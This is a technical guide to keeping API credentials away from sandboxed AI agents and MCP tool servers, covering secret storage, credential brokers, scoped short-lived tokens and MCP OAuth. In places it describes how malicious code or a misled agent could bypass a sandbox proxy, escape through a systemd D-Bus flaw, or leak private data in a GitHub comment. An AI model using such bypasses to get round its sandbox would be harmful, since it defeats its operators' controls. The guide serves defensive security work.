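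GNOME Keyring can run on an unattended machine, where nobody is there to type the password, because `gnome-keyring-daemon --unlock` reads it from standard input. But a script has to get that password from somewhere, and if it comes from a plaintext file, anyone who can read the file can open the keyring.

The same problem can make a secret manager less secure than the file it replaced. Suppose the developer moves her GitHub token to AWS Secrets Manager and saves a long-lived AWS key in `~/.aws/credentials` so that the wrapper can fetch it. If that key can read all 60 of her team's secrets, a thief who copies that file can get 60 secrets instead of one.

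She can reduce this risk in several ways:

- **Limit what the first credential can read.** An AWS policy can allow a key to read one named secret. 1Password offers service accounts, meant for automated use, that can be limited to chosen vaults.
- **Use a sign-in that expires.** On a laptop, signing in through the company's login page gives the AWS tools temporary credentials. A thief can still copy them, but they stop working within hours.
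- **Use the machine's own identity.** On a cloud machine, the wrapper can get temporary credentials from the metadata service, so nobody has to save a key. The wrapper runs outside the container, so this works even when the company blocks the container from the metadata address.
- **Protect the wrapper's files.** If a sandboxed agent can edit the wrapper, the user will run the agent's code outside the sandbox with access to the vault. Docker advises keeping such programs, and any configuration they load, outside folders that a sandbox can write to. It also runs them from a new temporary directory, so that they don't pick up settings from the project.

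A secret manager can also log which identity read a secret and when, if the company turns logging on. These logs help the company work out what a thief may have taken, but they don't show what the server did with the secret afterwards.

### Mounting a secret as a file in memory

The wrapper can also write the secret to a file in memory and mount that file in the container. On most Linux systems, the folder named in `XDG_RUNTIME_DIR` is in memory and only its owner can open it:

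```bash
#!/bin/sh
umask 077
dir="$XDG_RUNTIME_DIR/issues"
mkdir -p "$dir"
trap 'rm -f "$dir/token"' EXIT
op read op://Work/issue-server/token > "$dir/token" || exit 1
docker run --rm -i --name issues \
  -v "$dir/token:/run/secrets/github_token:ro" \
  -e GITHUB_TOKEN_FILE=/run/secrets/github_token \
  example/issue-server
```

`docker inspect` then shows only the file's path. The file disappears when the server exits or the machine restarts. When memory runs short, Linux may move some of its contents to disk, so the swap space should be encrypted.

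The tool server has to support reading a token from a file. The variable name `GITHUB_TOKEN_FILE` is a common convention, but this image may not follow it. If a start-up script inside the container copies the token from the file into an environment variable, child processes will inherit it again. Docker Compose also mounts secrets under `/run/secrets`, but if a secret comes from a file on the laptop, that file stays on disk.

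### Comparing the four kinds of storage

The table shows how well each kind of storage protects the token, assuming that the plaintext file has mode 0600 and the developer uses the secret manager through a wrapper.

| Threat | Plaintext file | OS keychain | Secret manager | File in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental commit | Protected only if the file is outside the repository | Protected | Protected: the repository contains only a reference | Protected |
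| Backup | Not protected | Protected by encryption, if the password is strong | Protected, unless the backup includes the first credential | Protected |
| Another user of the machine | Protected, except from an administrator | Protected, except from an administrator who can act as her | Protected, except from an administrator who can act as her | Protected, except from an administrator |
| Malware under her account | Not protected | Partly protected on macOS; usually not on Windows or Linux | Protected only while the vault is locked and the malware can't read the first credential | Not protected while the file exists |
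| The tool server itself | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The keychain and 1Password are both good choices for the developer's laptop. The keychain needs no extra account, while 1Password makes it easier to share the entry with her team. With either one, she has to delete the plaintext original.

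## Keeping the secret outside the sandbox with a credential broker

None of the four kinds of storage protects the developer's GitHub token from the tool server, because the server receives the real token when it starts. A credential broker runs outside the sandbox and holds the real token. The server gets only a placeholder that GitHub would reject, and the broker swaps in the real token as each approved request leaves the sandbox.

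An SSH agent is an older form of this idea, but it only has to sign a challenge. A bearer token has to be in the request itself, so a broker must be able to read and change what the server sends.

### One request through a broker

Suppose the server posts a comment on issue 42 in the developer's repository, `acme/app`. It reads `GITHUB_TOKEN` as usual, finds the placeholder there and prepares this request:

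```http
POST /repos/acme/app/issues/42/comments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-7f3a

{"body": "Fixed in the latest build."}
```

1. **The sandbox routes the connection to the broker.** The server asks the broker, which acts as a web proxy, to connect it to `api.github.com`. An ordinary proxy would now pass along encrypted data that it can't read.
2. **The broker ends the encrypted connection.** It presents its own certificate for `api.github.com`. The server accepts this because the sandbox trusts the certificate authority (CA) that signed it, and the broker controls that CA. The broker can now read the request.
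3. **It checks the destination.** Every broker checks the host. Some also check the method (`POST`) and the path.
4. **It inserts the secret.** The broker gets the real token from a keychain or secret manager and puts it in the `Authorization` header.
5. **It forwards the request.** The broker opens a second encrypted connection, checks GitHub's real certificate and sends the request.
6. **It returns the reply.** Some brokers first search the reply for the secret and mask it.

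Infisical's *Agent Vault*, the launch post for an open-source broker, describes much the same sequence. The server's code doesn't have to change, and `docker inspect` now shows only the placeholder.

Anyone who has the CA's private key can impersonate any website to the programs that trust that CA. Infisical says it protects this key the same way it protects the stored credentials. Cloudflare creates a temporary CA for each sandbox and keeps the private key outside the sandbox, according to its *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026). The developer should add the broker's CA only to the container's list of trusted CAs, not to her laptop's.

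Some programs ignore the system's list of CAs and use their own. *Credential proxy*, a guide to the open-source secrets tool fnox, describes setting the standard environment variables that point such programs to the broker's CA file. Other programs check a token's format before they use it, so fnox lets the user choose a placeholder that begins with `ghp_`, like a classic GitHub token.

### Three designs

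#### A changed base URL

Many client libraries let the user change the base URL, the first part of every address they call. The server could then call `http://127.0.0.1:8080/github/repos/acme/app`, where a broker listens on the same machine, instead of `https://api.github.com/repos/acme/app`. The server sends its request to the broker unencrypted, so this design doesn't need a CA.

The open-source agent sandbox nono works this way. In its source file *reverse.rs*, from April 2026, the proxy takes the service name from the request path and looks up that service's rules. If the rules don't permit the method and path, the proxy returns an error. Otherwise, it checks the placeholder, which nono calls a phantom token, and inserts the real credential only if the placeholder is correct.

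Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project that includes a nono demonstration, describes a phantom token as a random value that lasts for one session. Another process on the machine that finds the proxy's port can't use the proxy without the token. A stolen token doesn't work at GitHub, which doesn't recognize it. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) reports that nono has since added a version that expires when a single tool call finishes.

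This design works only if the software allows a different address. GitHub's API also returns full URLs that begin with `https://api.github.com`, such as the link to the next page of results. A library that follows one bypasses the broker, and either the sandbox blocks the connection or GitHub rejects the phantom token.

#### An intercepting proxy

The six-step request above used an intercepting proxy, which works with most HTTPS software because the addresses stay the same. But the user has to set up the CA, and the broker can read everything the server sends to an intercepted service, including customer data in bug reports. nono's later intercepting mode reduces how much the broker can read by decrypting traffic only for hosts that need a credential or a rule and passing the rest through unread.

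#### A gateway to the tool server

A gateway keeps the tool server out of the agent's sandbox. The agent calls functions through the gateway, which runs or contacts the server and supplies any credential the server needs. Docker Sandboxes includes an MCP gateway that runs on the user's machine. According to Docker, the gateway authenticates to tool servers with secrets stored on that machine, and the sandboxed agent doesn't receive those secrets.

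With a gateway, the agent can call only the server's functions, while a sandboxed program behind a proxy can try any request the broker approves. A gateway also works whether the server connects to its service over HTTP or a database protocol. But a local tool server behind a gateway usually holds the real secret.

The developer's setup already resembles this design because her coding assistant reaches GitHub only through the issue tracker's functions. Adding a gateway wouldn't protect her token from a malicious library inside the server. She needs a broker between the server and GitHub for that.

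Infisical built an MCP gateway before Agent Vault. The company argues that a gateway covers too little, because agents also reach services through command-line tools, software libraries and direct API calls.

| | Changed base URL | Intercepting proxy | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user has to change | The address that the software calls | The CAs that the sandbox trusts | The agent's connection to the tool server |
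| What it works with | Software with a configurable address | Most HTTPS software | MCP functions, whatever protocol the server uses behind them |
| What can read the real secret | The broker | The broker | The gateway, and usually a local tool server |

### Docker Sandboxes in detail

Docker Sandboxes runs an intercepting proxy on the user's machine. Each kit declares the services its agent uses, and each service has a list of domains. The proxy adds a secret stored for the built-in `github` service to HTTPS requests to six domains: `api.github.com`, `github.com`, `raw.githubusercontent.com`, `gist.github.com`, `copilot.github.com` and `api.githubcopilot.com`. The May 2026 edition of Docker's *Credentials* listed only the first two, so an update can send a token to more domains without its owner choosing to allow it.

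Kits that come with Docker Sandboxes can use these services without asking. Other kits need the user's approval for each credential and the domains that may receive it. Docker saves the answers in a file, `credentials.yaml`. If the developer used someone else's kit for her issue tracker, she could approve a single domain:

```yaml
bindings:
  github:
    apiKey:
      domains: [api.github.com]
```

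OAuth tokens have a separate list, so approving a domain for one kind of credential doesn't approve it for the other. The file contains no secrets, but anyone who can edit it may be able to approve new destinations, so it should stay outside any folder a sandbox can write to. In an automated build, nobody can answer the prompt, so the sandbox starts without the credential, and Docker prints a warning if the kit marks it as required.

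A kit can also request a credential only for installation. Before the agent starts, the proxy stops adding that credential to requests for install-only domains.

#### Custom secrets

With a custom secret, the user chooses the host and the header. The developer could set one up like this:

```bash
sbx secret set-custom --sandbox issues --host api.github.com \
  --env GITHUB_TOKEN --header Authorization \
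  --ref 'op://Work/issue-server/token'
```

The sandbox gets a generated placeholder that begins with `sbx-cs-`. The proxy replaces it only in the chosen header. If the placeholder appears in another header or in the request body, the proxy sends it unchanged.

In May, the proxy replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request to the right domain. A malicious library could have put the placeholder in a GitHub comment, and the proxy would have replaced it with the real token before GitHub published the comment. Limiting substitution to headers prevents this leak.

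A wildcard host can also expose the secret. Docker accepts `*.example.com` as a host, which covers every name one level below `example.com`. If `example.com` lets customers choose their own subdomains, an attacker can register one and have the proxy send the real secret to it.

#### Plain HTTP and returned secrets

The proxy doesn't insert secrets into plain HTTP requests, which anyone along the network path could read. It still forwards these requests if the network rules allow them, without removing any credential the client added. It refuses to exchange OAuth tokens over plain HTTP.

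A service may send a secret back, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. After inserting a custom secret, the proxy searches the reply's headers and body for the original value and three encoded forms (JSON-escaped, percent-encoded and Base64), and masks any match. It rejects partial replies, presumably because part of a secret wouldn't match. Docker says this filtering can't guarantee that secrets stay hidden. The proxy doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, and it can miss a secret that a service has split across several fields.

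Docker describes masking only for custom secrets, which are still experimental, and recommends using its built-in services instead. For the issue tracker, a custom secret limited to one host and one header still seems the better choice, although Docker may change how the feature works.

#### Settings that weaken the protection

A kit can set `passthrough: true` for an OAuth sign-in, which sends the real token into the sandbox. Anyone using an unfamiliar kit should search its definition for this setting.

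Docker's example for the `github` service runs `gh auth token` to get the token from the user's own login to GitHub's command-line tool. That token normally covers every repository she can use. The sandbox can't read the token but can use all its permissions, so the 320 repository-hours of daily misuse calculated earlier remain. The developer should therefore give the broker a narrower token.

### Other brokers

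In a hands-on check of Docker Sandboxes published by DZone, the writer searched a sandbox's environment variables after an agent had made dozens of API calls. The search found no credentials, but it did find the expected variable pointing to Docker's proxy. This supports Docker's basic claim, but the check didn't cover masking or attempts to get around the proxy. Most other accounts of how brokers behave, including those summarized below, come from the companies and projects that make the brokers.

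| Broker | How requests reach it | What its rules can check |
|---|---|---|
| Infisical Agent Vault | `HTTPS_PROXY`, an environment variable that names a proxy, plus network rules that block other routes | The host |
| LangSmith's auth proxy | The sandbox's network sends all traffic through it | The host and path |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | A proxy that belongs to the sandbox | The host, port and path, and which program is calling |
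| Cloudflare's outbound Workers | The platform intercepts web requests | Anything that the customer's code can examine |

Agent Vault users add a host and specify how to authenticate to it. Infisical released Agent Vault as an experimental research preview and expected to add firewall rules later.

*How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes a broker that can fetch a credential from another program when it needs one. This suits OAuth tokens that differ between users or expire quickly, because the long-lived refresh token stays outside the sandbox. If that program fails or returns something malformed, the broker rejects the sandbox's request.

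OpenShell applies two separate checks. Its network rules must allow the calling program to contact the destination, and the credential must belong to that host, port and path. If only the first check passes, OpenShell refuses the request, according to NVIDIA's *Providers*. With an optional setting described in NVIDIA's *Providers v2*, attaching a credential to a sandbox also adds the network rules for its service, which saves work but can let the sandbox reach a new destination.

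Cloudflare's customers write their rules in JavaScript and can change them while a sandbox is running. One example lets a sandbox install its packages, then cuts off web access. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) promises "full control over what leaves the sandbox", but the customer's code has to provide that control. Cloudflare's own examples check only the host before inserting a secret.

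### Why a host is too broad a limit

GitHub's API uses one host for reading a bug report, downloading private code and adding a collaborator. If the broker checks only the host, it adds the token to all of these requests.

In the table, the broker holds the developer's broad token, and `acme/app` is one of the repositories she administers. The last column shows a broker that lets the server read issues and post comments in `acme/app` and refuses all other requests.

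| Request from malicious code | Host rule | Method and path rule |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /repos/acme/app/issues/42` (read an issue) | Allowed | Allowed |
| `POST /repos/acme/app/issues/42/comments` (post a comment) | Allowed | Allowed |
| `GET /repos/acme/billing/contents/rates.json` (read code in another repository) | Allowed | Refused |
| `PUT /repos/acme/app/collaborators/mallory` (invite a collaborator) | Allowed | Refused |
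| `PATCH /repos/acme/app` (change settings, such as making the repository public) | Allowed | Refused |

The invitation is especially harmful, because it gives the attacker's own account access that doesn't go through the broker.

Path rules can also be too broad. Loganathan's example rule adds a GitHub token to requests for `/repos/*`, which would cover every repository the token can reach, as well as the invitation request above. The rule in fnox's example covers only `GET`, `POST` and `PATCH` requests to addresses under `/repos/example/`, so it excludes other owners' repositories and the `PUT` request that sends an invitation. Method and path rules are optional in a broker from Lens, a company that makes Kubernetes tools. Without them, the broker adds the secret to every request to the domain.

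Some brokers refuse a request that matches no rule, while others may forward it without the secret. Forwarding it this way protects the developer's token, but code that brought its own GitHub token could still use the connection.

Writing these rules takes some knowledge of the service:

- GitHub also has a GraphQL API, which receives nearly every operation as a `POST` to `/graphql`. A path rule can't tell reading an issue from changing a repository there, so the developer should block that path if her server doesn't need it.
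- Git uses `POST` requests even to download code over HTTPS. A rule that allows only `GET`, like one of Cloudflare's examples, would break downloads.
- The broker and the service must interpret a path in the same way. If a broker compares the raw text but the service resolves `..` to the folder above, an attacker might start with an approved path and end up somewhere else.

A narrow token is still the firmer limit, because GitHub enforces it no matter how a request is sent. Broker rules are useful where GitHub's permissions are too coarse. For example, a token that can comment on issues can also edit and close them, but the broker can allow only requests that post comments.

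### What an attacker can still take

Malicious code in the container no longer has a GitHub token to exfiltrate, but it can still exfiltrate private files. It can request any file that the broker's rules and the token allow, and the broker will attach the real token to each request. The code can then send the files to any permitted destination.

Attackers can exfiltrate data without stealing a credential if they already control a program that can use one. In the Pac-Man demonstration, the agent published the private data with its own GitHub functions, so a broker holding the same token would not have prevented the leak. Infisical distinguishes between exfiltrating credentials and exfiltrating data, but it presents data exfiltration as something attackers do after stealing a credential.

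Even the strict rules in the table let the server read every issue in `acme/app` and post comments there. If the repository is public, a misled agent could still publish an internal log file in a comment, because the broker would allow any text sent with a permitted method and path.

An egress allowlist that permits GitHub doesn't stop a malicious server from posting stolen data there with the attacker's own token. Some brokers can block this by replacing the token. Agent Vault removes any credential the client attached and inserts its own, and Docker's built-in services overwrite the authentication header. GitHub then receives the developer's token, which can't write to the attacker's repository if its scope is narrow.

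A broker that only replaces placeholders doesn't have this advantage, because the attacker's token isn't a placeholder and will probably pass through unchanged. Docker's custom secrets appear to work this way. They put tighter limits on where the developer's token can go than the built-in service does, but they may not stop an attacker's token from leaving.

### Traffic that a broker can't handle

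A simple broker may not work for the developer's storage credential. Amazon's clients sign each request with the secret instead of sending it, so a container that holds only a placeholder produces a signature that Amazon rejects. Replacing text in the header can't fix that signature, so the broker has to discard it and sign the request again with the real key. NVIDIA says OpenShell does this and that it works with `curl` and boto3, Amazon's Python library.

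Database clients usually use the database's own protocol, not HTTP, to prove they know the password, and a web proxy can't rewrite that traffic. Infisical says Agent Vault can store database credentials, but the proxy it describes handles only HTTP. OpenShell doesn't replace placeholders in non-HTTP traffic either. For a database, a gateway or a proxy built for that database is a better fit.

Git has a similar problem over SSH. Over HTTPS it can use a broker, but it sends the username and token together in a Base64-encoded header, so a plain-text search would miss the placeholder. OpenShell decodes the header, replaces the placeholder and encodes the header again.

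Some programs use certificate pinning and accept only certificates or keys that their makers chose in advance, so they reject the broker's certificate even if the sandbox trusts its CA. nono treats this as a failure instead of falling back to a connection it doesn't read. If the program allows a different base URL, the first design may still work.

### Bypasses and echoed secrets

A proxy set only by `HTTPS_PROXY` is easy to bypass. Most web software follows the variable, but any code in the sandbox can delete it or ignore it and connect directly. Infisical acknowledges this and tells users to block all other outgoing traffic. NanoClaw, which runs agents in containers, offers such a block as a separate measure. Loganathan says the LangSmith proxy doesn't depend on the variable because the platform controls the sandbox's network.

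Getting around the broker doesn't reveal the token, since GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects it. But if the network allows direct connections, malicious code can send out the data it has already read, and the broker's rules and logs won't cover that traffic.

In June 2026, advisories described three flaws of this kind in nono-py, nono's package for Python:

- On Linux kernels too old to support the sandbox's usual network rules, a program could delete the proxy variables and connect directly, according to GitLab's *GHSA-72w7-mf9g-733p* (2026).
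- An empty list of allowed hosts meant that every host was allowed, apart from cloud metadata addresses. A user who had set up only a credential route might reasonably expect everything else to be blocked, as GitLab's *GHSA-9j7f-3r4p-pwh6* (2026) points out.
- Policy files could contain misspelled restrictions, which nono-py silently ignored, according to GitLab's *GHSA-m8j6-rc5x-wv36* (2026).

As GitLab describes them, these flaws weakened the network restrictions but didn't expose the stored secrets. All three could make users wrongly believe their restrictions were working, so the developer should try a forbidden connection from inside her container instead of relying on the configuration file.

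A broker can also leak the real secret into the sandbox if the service repeats part of the request in its reply. Some services do this in error messages, and developers sometimes leave a test page running that displays every header it receives. Malicious code that finds such a page on an approved host can read the secret. The April version of nono's proxy returned replies without masking anything.

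The risk grows with the number of places where a broker inserts secrets. OpenShell can replace placeholders in URLs as well as headers, because some services expect a key in the URL. Many services repeat the requested URL in their replies, for instance in links to further results, and NVIDIA says that OpenShell doesn't rewrite reply content, so the key can end up in the sandbox. A user who doesn't need keys in URLs is better off with a broker that handles only headers.

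### The broker as a target

A broker gathers secrets in one place, which makes it attractive to attackers. It also often runs on the same machine as the agent, so Infisical's local version relies on an operating-system sandbox to stop the agent from reading the proxy's files, the user's keychain and other credential files. If that sandbox fails, the placeholders offer little protection.

nono's sandbox had a flaw of this kind on Linux. According to OSV's *GHSA-27vp-2mmc-vmh3* (2026), a sandboxed program could contact systemd over the user's D-Bus connection and ask it to start a command outside the sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-47128* (2026) gives 0.55.0 as the first fixed version. A command started this way runs under the user's account, where it can probably read an unlocked keyring and everything the broker keeps there. The advisory rates the flaw as medium, 6.1 out of 10, with no loss of confidentiality.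 That seems too low for a sandbox that people use to protect credentials.

The sandbox may also contain a credential for the broker. Agent Vault puts one in the `HTTPS_PROXY` address, where any code in the sandbox can read it. If the broker accepts connections from the internet, anyone who copies this credential could use GitHub through the broker from another computer. The broker should accept connections only from the sandbox's network, and the credential for the broker should stop working when the session ends.

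For her three credentials, the developer could decide as follows:

| Credential | Does a broker fit? | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | Yes | Gives the broker a token for one repository, and limits it to reading issues and posting comments if the broker supports such rules |
| Storage credential | Only if the broker can sign requests again | Uses such a broker, or gives the server a short-lived credential for the one folder |
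| Deploy key | No, because Git uses it over SSH | Keeps the read-only key file |

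## Issuing short-lived tokens with narrow scope

A broker adds the real GitHub token to every request it approves, so malicious code in the container can still do whatever the token permits. The developer therefore needs to give the broker a token that permits less and expires sooner.

Scope and lifetime are separate controls. A token that can only read issues in one repository exposes nothing else, whether it lasts an hour or a year. In the earlier repository-hours calculation, a shorter lifetime reduced only the exposure after theft, while a narrower scope also reduced misuse of tokens that had not been stolen. If there is time to fix only one, scope should usually come first.

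### A GitHub token for one repository

Registering a GitHub App gives a program its own identity and permissions on GitHub, instead of a person's. The owner of an account or organization installs the app on all or selected repositories. The app can then request installation access tokens, which expire after one hour.

1. **Register the app.** The developer gives it permission to read and write issues. Git already reads the code with the deploy key, so the app doesn't need access to code.
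2. **Install it on `acme/app` only.** If she doesn't own the organization, an owner may have to approve this.
3. **Store the private key.** GitHub generates a private key for the app, and she saves it in the OS keychain, outside the container.
4. **Sign a statement.** A small helper program on her laptop uses the key to sign a JSON Web Token (JWT), which identifies the app and lasts no more than ten minutes.
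5. **Request the installation token.** The helper sends the JWT to GitHub with the repository and permissions that the token should have:

   ```http
   POST /app/installations/<installation-id>/access_tokens HTTP/1.1
   Host: api.github.com
   Authorization: Bearer <signed JWT>

   {"repositories": ["app"], "permissions": {"issues": "write"}}
   ```

6. **Check the reply.** It contains the token, its expiry time, its permissions and, where applicable, its repositories. The helper compares these with what it requested and passes the token to the broker.

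The request can only narrow the app's existing access. According to GitHub, if the helper leaves out `repositories`, the token covers every repository in the installation, and if it leaves out `permissions`, the token gets all the app's permissions. Omitting either field therefore broadens the token's access without causing an error. This does no harm to the developer, because she limited the app itself in the first two steps, but it matters for an app that a whole company shares.

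GitHub suggests a simpler method: let its Octokit libraries request each token and replace it when it expires. The library needs the app's private key to do this, so it should run in the helper, outside the sandbox. If the tool server ran Octokit itself, malicious code in the server could copy the key and create tokens for as long as the key existed.

In April 2026 GitHub began introducing a new format for installation tokens, which are no longer exactly 40 characters long. A log filter that recognizes tokens by their old length could miss the new ones.

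#### Compared with personal access tokens

| | Classic personal access token | Fine-grained personal access token | Installation token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Every one that the user can access | The ones that the user selects | The ones in the request, if the app has access to them |
| Permissions | Broad groups | Separate settings for issues, code, administration and so on | The same separate settings |
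| Lifetime | The user's choice | The user's choice, within any limit that the organization sets | One hour |
| Whose name appears on comments | The user's | The user's | The app's |
| Long-lived secret | The token itself | The token itself | The app's private key |

Classic tokens remain in use partly because fine-grained ones can't do everything. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a few API functions accept only classic tokens. Outside collaborators, who can use an organization's repository without being members, also need a classic token to reach it. Organizations can restrict classic tokens, and GitHub deactivates either kind of token if the user loses access to the resource.

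A fine-grained token for one repository is often good enough for one developer on one laptop, especially if it stays in a broker. It takes a few minutes to create and needs no helper program. An app is worth the extra work when a team shares the server, or when the container has to hold the token because no broker is available.

### An AWS session for one folder

The issue-tracking server also needs to read one folder of the team's storage. Its current key never expires and can read, write and delete every file in that storage.

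An AWS role is an identity with permissions but no permanent key. A user or program that assumes the role receives temporary credentials. Whoever creates the role writes a trust policy, which specifies who can assume it, and a permissions policy, which specifies what it can do. Whoever assumes the role can add a session policy, which applies only to that session.

Suppose the team keeps its files in a storage area called `acme-files`. This session policy allows the server to list and read the `bug-reports` folder:

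```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-files/bug-reports/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-files",
      "Condition": {"StringLike": {"s3:prefix": "bug-reports/*"}}
    }
  ]
}
```

The helper on her laptop saves the policy as `bug-reports.json` and runs this command:

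```bash
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/issue-server \
  --role-session-name issue-server-laptop \
  --duration-seconds 3600 \
  --policy file://bug-reports.json
```

AWS returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token, and the helper passes all three to the container or the broker. The session name appears in AWS's logs, so a name that identifies the tool server makes it easier to find out later what the server did.

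A session policy can only narrow the role. AWS's *AssumeRole* defines the session's permissions as the intersection of the role's own policy and the session policy, so an action must appear in both. Suppose the role can read, write and delete everything in `acme-files`, and someone has also added permission to start cloud machines to the session policy by mistake:

| Action | Does the role allow it? | Does the session policy allow it? | Can the server do it? |
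|---|---|---|---|
| Read `bug-reports` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read another folder | Yes | No | No |
| Delete a file in `bug-reports` | Yes | No | No |
| Start a cloud machine | No | Yes | No |

If the helper omits `--policy`, the session gets all the role's permissions. A role that can only read one folder is therefore safer than a broad role with a session policy. Session policies are more useful when several tool servers share a role, or when the folder changes between sessions. They are limited to 2,048 characters, which is too short for a long list of folders. The developer should also check the storage area's own policy, because it can grant access directly to a particular session.

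A session lasts one hour by default, but it can last from 15 minutes to the role's maximum, which an administrator sets between one and 12 hours. In role chaining, where someone uses one role's session to assume another role, AWS rejects requests for sessions longer than an hour. This may affect the developer, because signing in through a company's login page usually gives her a role session already.

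Temporary AWS credentials can still be broad and long-lived. For example, the `GetSessionToken` operation gives a user credentials for up to 36 hours and doesn't accept a session policy. A tool server with those credentials would have nearly all of the user's permissions.

#### Removing the stored cloud key

The helper still has to prove its identity to AWS before it can assume the role. If it does this with a permanent key in a file, the developer still has a long-lived secret to protect. Identity federation removes the need for that key by letting AWS accept proof of identity from another organization's sign-in system.

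Suppose the company runs the issue-tracking server on a platform outside AWS that can issue signed identity tokens:

1. An administrator registers the platform with AWS as an identity provider and names it in the role's trust policy.
2. The platform gives the helper a signed token that identifies the job or machine.
3. The helper sends this token to AWS in an `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity` request.
4. AWS checks the signature and the trust policy, then returns temporary credentials.

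Anyone with a suitable identity token can make this request, so the trust policy should name the company's own project and, where possible, the particular job. If the policy accepts every token from a platform with thousands of customers, any of those customers may be able to assume the role. The identity token also has to stay outside the container, because malicious code there could use it to request a session without the session policy.

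### A restricted database account

Databases rarely issue tokens with adjustable scopes, so an administrator usually limits a tool server by creating an account for it. If the issue-tracking server had to look up bugs in a PostgreSQL database, the administrator could run:

```sql
CREATE ROLE issue_reader LOGIN VALID UNTIL '2026-12-31';
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE support TO issue_reader;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO issue_reader;
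GRANT SELECT (id, title, status) ON bugs TO issue_reader;
```

The administrator would then set the password with the `\password` command, which keeps it out of the command history. The account can read three columns of one table but not a fourth that holds customers' email addresses, unless the database grants wider access to all its users.

These permissions limit access more firmly than a read-only mode set in the tool server or on the connection, because malicious code that has the password can open its own connection without that mode. The expiry date only blocks new logins with the password and doesn't close connections that are already open.

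### OAuth between a client and a tool server

The tokens so far let the tool server act on a service behind it. OAuth can also control who may call the tool server itself, if the server runs over HTTP. Suppose the developer's company moves the issue-tracking server to `https://issues.acme.example/mcp`. Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, her host application connects like this:

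1. **Refusal.** The host application's client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a document about itself, ideally with the scopes the client needs.
2. **Discovery.** The client reads that document to find the authorization server, which handles sign-in.
3. **Identification.** The client tells the authorization server which program it is. The preferred ID is now a web address where the client's makers publish its name and the addresses to which a browser may return after sign-in.
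4. **Sign-in.** The client creates a one-time secret and opens the developer's browser at the authorization server. The link contains a hash of the secret, the scopes it wants and a `resource` parameter with the tool server's address.
5. **Consent.** She signs in, reads what the client is asking for and approves it.
6. **Return.** The browser goes back to the client with a short-lived code. If the reply also names the authorization server that issued the code, the client checks that it is the one it contacted.
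7. **Exchange.** The client sends the code and the one-time secret to the authorization server and receives an access token. An attacker who intercepted the code couldn't use it without the secret.
8. **Use.** The client attaches the access token to every request, and the tool server checks that it is valid and meant for that server.

The client may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without the developer signing in again. For desktop applications and other clients that can't protect a built-in password, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If a thief and the real client both try to use the same refresh token, the server can detect the reuse and cancel access.

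#### Binding a token to one server

The `resource` parameter stops a malicious tool server from collecting tokens for another service. The blog den.dev describes an attack in which a malicious server impersonates a legitimate one, so the user signs in to a service she trusts. The client then gives the token to the malicious server, which uses it to read her data at the real service. With the `resource` parameter, the client requests a token for the address it is actually connected to. The legitimate service rejects that token because it names a different server.

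Clients must always send the parameter, but it works only if the authorization server supports it, according to the Model Context Protocol security guidance. A client may not be able to tell whether it does, because the OAuth standard that defines the parameter doesn't require the authorization server to confirm which resource a token covers, according to *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025), a draft proposal to add such a confirmation. The tool server's own check in the last step therefore matters even when every client behaves correctly.

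#### Using a separate token for the next service

The issue-tracking server must not forward the developer's token to GitHub. It needs its own GitHub token, which the company can supply in two ways.

A single installation token for all employees is simple to set up, but it identifies only the app to GitHub. An employee without access to `acme/app` on GitHub might still read its issues through the tool server, unless the server checks each employee's permissions itself.

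Alternatively, each employee can also sign in to GitHub, and the server stores each employee's token separately. GitHub then enforces each person's permissions, but the server becomes a more valuable target because it holds many people's tokens.

### Local servers and the changing rules

None of this applies to the developer's present setup, which uses stdio. Under the July 2026 specification, the latest as of November 2026, stdio servers should still take credentials from the environment, a rule that dates back to the March 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The specification doesn't set a scope or lifetime for those credentials, so a permanent token for every repository and a one-hour token for a single repository both comply.

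Which rules apply depends on the type of connection, not on where the server runs. A tool server that supports authorization and listens on an HTTP port should therefore follow the HTTP rules, even on the developer's own laptop.

The rules for HTTP servers have changed in every revision, starting with the framework that Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced in March 2025:

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
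|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization rules |
| March 2025 | The first framework, which builds on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Tool servers must identify their authorization server, and clients must send the `resource` parameter |
| November 2025 | Clients can request more scopes as they need them, and a web address becomes the recommended client ID |
| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer's name if the reply contains one, and must not reuse their credentials with another authorization server |

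The July revision also deprecates dynamic client registration, the older method in which a client registers itself automatically. Existing servers can keep using it for now, but Model Context Protocol (2026) says a future version will remove it.

Checking the issuer's name protects a client that uses several authorization servers, one of which may be malicious and try to obtain a code that another issued. However, the authorization server only "should" include its name, which is weaker than a requirement. If the name is missing and the server hasn't announced that it sends one, the client skips the check.

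### How many internet-facing servers use OAuth

Many HTTP servers don't follow these rules. In *Exposed by Design*, a report on four scans from July 2026, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet and tested 414 of them. Of those tested, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth.

The figure measures whether a client must sign in to the tool server with OAuth. It doesn't measure how servers store or limit their own credentials for the services behind them, which is mostly what Astrix's 8.5% concerned. The scan also excluded stdio servers, which nobody can reach from the internet.

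Some of the 380 servers without OAuth still require a static token or an API key, although Padilla sometimes writes as if lacking OAuth meant being open to everyone. Padilla counted servers that need no credential in only one of the four scans, and found 106 among 464, or about 23%.

The scan probably overstates how rare OAuth is, because Padilla left out servers that answered the first request with an authentication error, as a server that enforces OAuth should. Padilla also worked alone, and 41.6% of the servers in the third scan had disappeared three days later, so another scan could give quite different results.

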